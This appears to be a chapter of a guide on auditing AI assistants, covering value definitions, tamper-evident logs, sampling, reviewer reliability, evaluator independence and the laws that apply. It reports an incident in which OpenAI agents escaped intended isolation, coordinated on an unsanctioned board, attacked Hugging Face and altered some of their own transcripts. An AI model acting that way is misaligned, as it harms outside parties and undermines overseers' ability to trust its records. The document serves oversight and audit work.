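| The specification changes | The European Union bans battery cages for hens | The checkable properties |

Revising the definition of a value can change its score even when behaviour stays the same. Suppose members decide that access matters more to fairness. They raise its weight from 0.2 to 0.4, lower the weight of reciprocity from 0.5 to 0.3, and leave even workload at 0.3. The same behaviour could then score 0.73 instead of 0.77. The community should date each version of the definition and calculate the score under both the old and new versions for a few months. Otherwise members may mistake the effect of the revision for a decline in behaviour, or an operator may use a revision to hide a real decline.

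In *Understanding value change*, Van de Poel (2022) separates describing a change in values from judging it. A change may be progress, regress or morally neutral, or people may not know enough to tell. He suggests treating values as beliefs about what is good, so that new information or experience can justify changing them.

Suppose the even-workload figure drops from 60% to 45%, and someone proposes removing it from the definition of fairness. Members have a reason to reconsider what fairness requires if they have learned from interviews that the busiest volunteers are retired and want more to do. But if the only new fact is that the figure has dropped, removing it would only hide the drift.

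Members' behaviour alone does not show that their values have changed. Tzeng and Dignum point out that people often compromise on a value briefly and later return to it. For example, an employee who values openness may keep something from a client during a negotiation. Similarly, a score that falls during a flu outbreak may rise again when volunteers recover.

People may also follow a practice that most of them privately reject, because each believes the others support it. Van de Poel cites surveys from Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso, where female genital cutting is widespread although few people say they approve of it. The community should therefore hold a secret ballot of its members before it changes a declared value. Only people should vote, because a shift in what the assistants do or write may result only from a supplier's update.

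## Independent audit of a deployed system

In the checks described so far, the app's operator keeps the record, chooses the judge model and publishes the results, and benefits if the results look good. In an audit, someone who doesn't run the system examines it against a stated standard, so they can test the operator's figures as well as the agents' behaviour.

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how three outside researchers examined the incident from inside OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research,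 an AI safety research group. In six days on site, they worked with about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files. They used roughly $400,000 of free API credits to run AI models that helped read the material.

### Fixing the standard

An auditor needs a written standard dated before the audit begins. Like a monitor's norms, it must be specific enough that a record could show the system failed to meet it. For example, the standard might be "Between 1 March and 31 May, no assistant sent a member's health details to anyone the member had not named".

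The standard also determines whether the audit checks a procedure or a value. Suppose the mutual-aid community publishes a procedure requiring a person to review every flagged message within two days (all details of this audit are invented). The three questions below need different evidence.

| Question | Standard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the operator review flags on time? | The published procedure | The review log |
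| Did assistants protect health details? | The written policy | Messages, and the list of people each member has named |
| Did the community treat members fairly? | The members' own definition of fairness | Outcomes for each member, and interviews, including with people who left |

An operator can pass on the first question and fail on the others. For example, it might review every flag within a day while its judge model misses most leaks. An audit of the 125% request limit would have passed the app that refused Marta's request. An auditor can compare behaviour with the members' definition of fairness, but has no special authority to decide what fairness means. The verdict should therefore name the version of the definition that the auditor used.

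Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence first, as scientists do. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead proposes that evaluators verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. The mutual-aid community could use both approaches, treating its norms as claims to test and investigating fairness in a more open-ended way.

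Wijk and colleagues worked from seven agreed questions rather than a standard, such as which models took part and how the agents collaborated. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The question was reasonable, but readers need to know who chose it because a company may prefer to blame a test rather than its model.

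The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigation could therefore establish what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had taken adequate care. Strictly, it was not an audit, and METR has been cautious about the word. Its earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says it had not intended to claim to have audited anything.

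### Securing the records

The auditor should get a copy of the records before anyone repairs the system, because a repair can destroy evidence. On 6 July, before the main incident, OpenAI replaced the software that agents had been using to communicate. OpenAI says this erased the messages on an earlier board. The period under investigation began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

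METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A log is more useful to an auditor if the operator can't rewrite it without being noticed. One way to protect it is with hashes, short codes calculated from a text that almost certainly change if the text does. If each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, an entry whose recorded time for Ana's delivery has been changed will no longer match the hash in the next entry.

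The operator could still recalculate every later hash. To guard against this, the community could send the latest hash to an outsider each evening. The outsider couldn't read members' messages from it, but could later show that someone had changed the log. Hashes don't show that an entry was true when the app saved it, or that the app saved everything.

Two further tests address those gaps. The auditor can pick 100 deliveries from the log and ask the recipients whether they received them, which detects false entries. The auditor can also ask randomly chosen members what help they received and look for each delivery in the log, which detects missing entries.

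Wijk and colleagues ran a test of the second kind. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched their transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most transcripts were missing some of the agent's activity, so they estimated their overall coverage at a bit over 90%.

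This test can't detect messages that never reached the board. Agents also communicated through other channels, though searches of the transcripts suggested that these carried only a small minority of the relevant messages.

The agents under examination may also have altered the evidence. The investigators found alterations in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. The mutual-aid community should therefore keep its log where no assistant can edit it.

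The investigators relied on OpenAI's statements for some of the evidence, because they could request datasets but could not search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. An audit report should mark such attestations separately from facts the auditor has checked.

### Drawing the sample

An auditor should choose the sample, or at least the rule for choosing it. OpenAI found the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a set can help explain how an attack unfolded, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many agents took part, because agents that stayed out were less likely to be included.

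For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for contact with the board. Some were already in the first set. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined in. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and this figure gives little indication of what those that didn't use the board would have done.

Even a random sample may be too small for a precise estimate. Of 30 agents the investigators chose at random, nine had received work that traced back to one coordinating agent. The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 17% to 48%.

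Rare but serious cases need a larger share of the sample. Suppose the community made 10,000 deliveries, of which 200 were medicine. A random sample of 300 would contain only about six medicine deliveries. The auditor could instead check 100 medicine deliveries and 200 others, then weight the results:

| | All deliveries | Checked | Late in sample | Estimated late in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 200 | 100 | 8 | 16 |
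| Everything else | 9,800 | 200 | 2 | 98 |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 10 | 114 |

The estimated late rate is 1.14%. Ten of the 300 deliveries checked were late, but that 3.3% is far too high an estimate for all deliveries because medicine made up a third of the sample and only 2% of deliveries.

### Examining the records

The auditor then compares each sampled record with the standard, interviews people who can explain the record and, where possible, runs experiments. Wijk and colleagues interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The investigators could not query the main model involved, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, so they could not test whether it would behave the same way under different conditions. OpenAI said its own researchers no longer had access to the model either.

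The amount of text was the greatest difficulty. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Reading one million tokens at an ordinary speed takes a person about 50 hours, so three people could not each have read even one such transcript in six days.

They therefore relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search the records and select passages for people to read. Wijk and colleagues said these AI readers were often unreliable. The readers wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which could make the agent's reasoning seem more innocent than it was.

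The AI reader used the same model as about 5% of the agents in the incident, which caused a further problem. The investigators did not notice any lies in the reader's analysis, but they were not confident they would have detected one. Still, they judged that the investigation could not have been done in the time available without AI help.

For the mutual-aid community, a smaller sample that people can read in full would often be better evidence than an AI summary of all the records. AI readers could then search the remaining records for cases worth adding to the sample.

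### Testing the examiners

An auditor should test the readers, human or AI, before relying on them. Wijk and colleagues spot-checked their AI readers' work, but some mistakes took a long time to find. For example, they first thought a common word in the messages referred to a project phase. On their third visit, they learned it was an agent's name.

An auditor can estimate how many violations the readers miss by mixing in records whose correct verdicts are already known, as with a judge model. The auditor can also give the same records to two readers who work separately. Suppose reader A finds 40 violations, reader B finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. B found 24 of A's 40, or 60%. If B also found 60% of all violations, the total is 30 / 0.6 = 50. Together the readers found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46, so they probably missed about four.

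Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that B is equally likely to find a violation whether or not A found it. As with committees of assistants, that assumption fails if both readers run the same model, and the method then underestimates how many violations they missed.

Competent examiners may still lack independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have to withdraw.

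METR's published policies address part of this criticism. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, though it accepts free access and credits. It relies on donations and says it will disclose any conflict of interest that it can't remove. In the OpenAI report, published before Gyges's article, the investigators acknowledged worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. This worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

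Cotra argues that evaluators should publish enough evidence for outside scientists to form their own views, which would also expose overly friendly evaluators. This answers the charge of bias well, since readers can check an evaluator's interpretation against the published evidence. It doesn't answer the objection about authority, because a company that can end the arrangement can also withhold the evidence from the evaluator.

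The mutual-aid community could give its auditor more protection by having members elect the auditor for a fixed term, paying the fee in advance from the members' own fund, and giving the operator no power to end the audit. The auditor would still have social ties, and should disclose those ties before the vote.

### The operator's response

The operator should see a draft, because it may know why a record looks wrong. In the OpenAI case, the exchange also produced better evidence. The investigators had planned a single two-day visit. After they questioned in their first report how OpenAI had put the data together, the company invited them back. After they noted in their second report that the data were incomplete, it invited them again and supplied the larger set of transcripts.

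The same step lets an operator soften the findings. After OpenAI commented on the draft, the investigators corrected errors and also changed the structure, emphasis and tone. Readers can't tell from the final text how much each change mattered. An auditor could publish a list of the changes made at the operator's request, along with the operator's written reply.

Delay is another risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. That makes sense for a security hole that others could exploit, but less so for a finding that the app treated older members unfairly. The community could set a limit of, say, 30 days, after which the auditor may publish even if the operator hasn't finished the repair.

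### Publication

A public report should give the standard, the sampling method, the verdicts and the limits of the evidence. OpenAI could redact any non-public information under its agreement with Wijk and colleagues. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, although the private report contained more than a hundred. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it in the report.

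A reviewer's statement about redactions is valuable because readers can't see what was removed. METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model and assessed the redactions, including their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them.

Redactions can still remove important evidence from a published audit. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers must rely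 on METR's judgement where the evidence was hardest to interpret.

The mutual-aid community has a different reason to redact, since its records contain members' diagnoses. A second auditor could read the full evidence in confidence and say publicly whether it supports the report.

### Access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside assessors have recently begun to work inside AI companies for longer periods. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions.

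A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with an agreed scope. The table compares the terms of these arrangements that the companies and assessors have made public.

| Assessor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like | Risk assessments, with some redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Its own findings, subject to redaction |
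| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, over four months | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests, over six weeks | One report, on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment and can appeal to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. Transluce may examine at least one internal-only model but may not publish results about it. The same restriction would have blocked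 most of the Hugging Face report, because nearly all the agents in that report ran on an internal model.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain its working conditions as an essential part of the agreement.

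OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September. Mowshowitz argues the pilot doesn't fulfil that promise, and researchers made the same criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Anthropic's terms for METR clearly allow broader access. But the redactions in METR's November report show that broad access doesn't guarantee the public will see more evidence. Anthropic also acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody has yet settled what information embedded evaluators should receive, how they should report or who should fund them.

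### What the law requires

These arrangements are voluntary, but some monitoring and reporting is compulsory. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. They must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime and, where relevant, study how it interacts with other AI systems. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days, and sooner for deaths and widespread harm.

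The Act's rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers then moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Providers can check the dates in force in the consolidated text. The mutual-aid app would probably not count as high-risk, but a version that a public authority used to decide who receives essential benefits could.

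Three US states have laws aimed at the largest developers of advanced models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the reporting rules, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the audit requirement.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
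| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

Illinois is the first state to require such audits. California's law also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so someone can check a developer's conduct against its written procedures. But a developer could fully comply with a weak framework, and an auditor who checked only compliance would have to pass the developer.

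The state laws apply to companies that develop the models, not to the mutual-aid community, which only uses them. From 2028, members may be able to learn whether the supplier of Jordi's assistant has passed an audit in Illinois. They would still need their own audit to find out whether his assistant has shared Marta's diagnosis.
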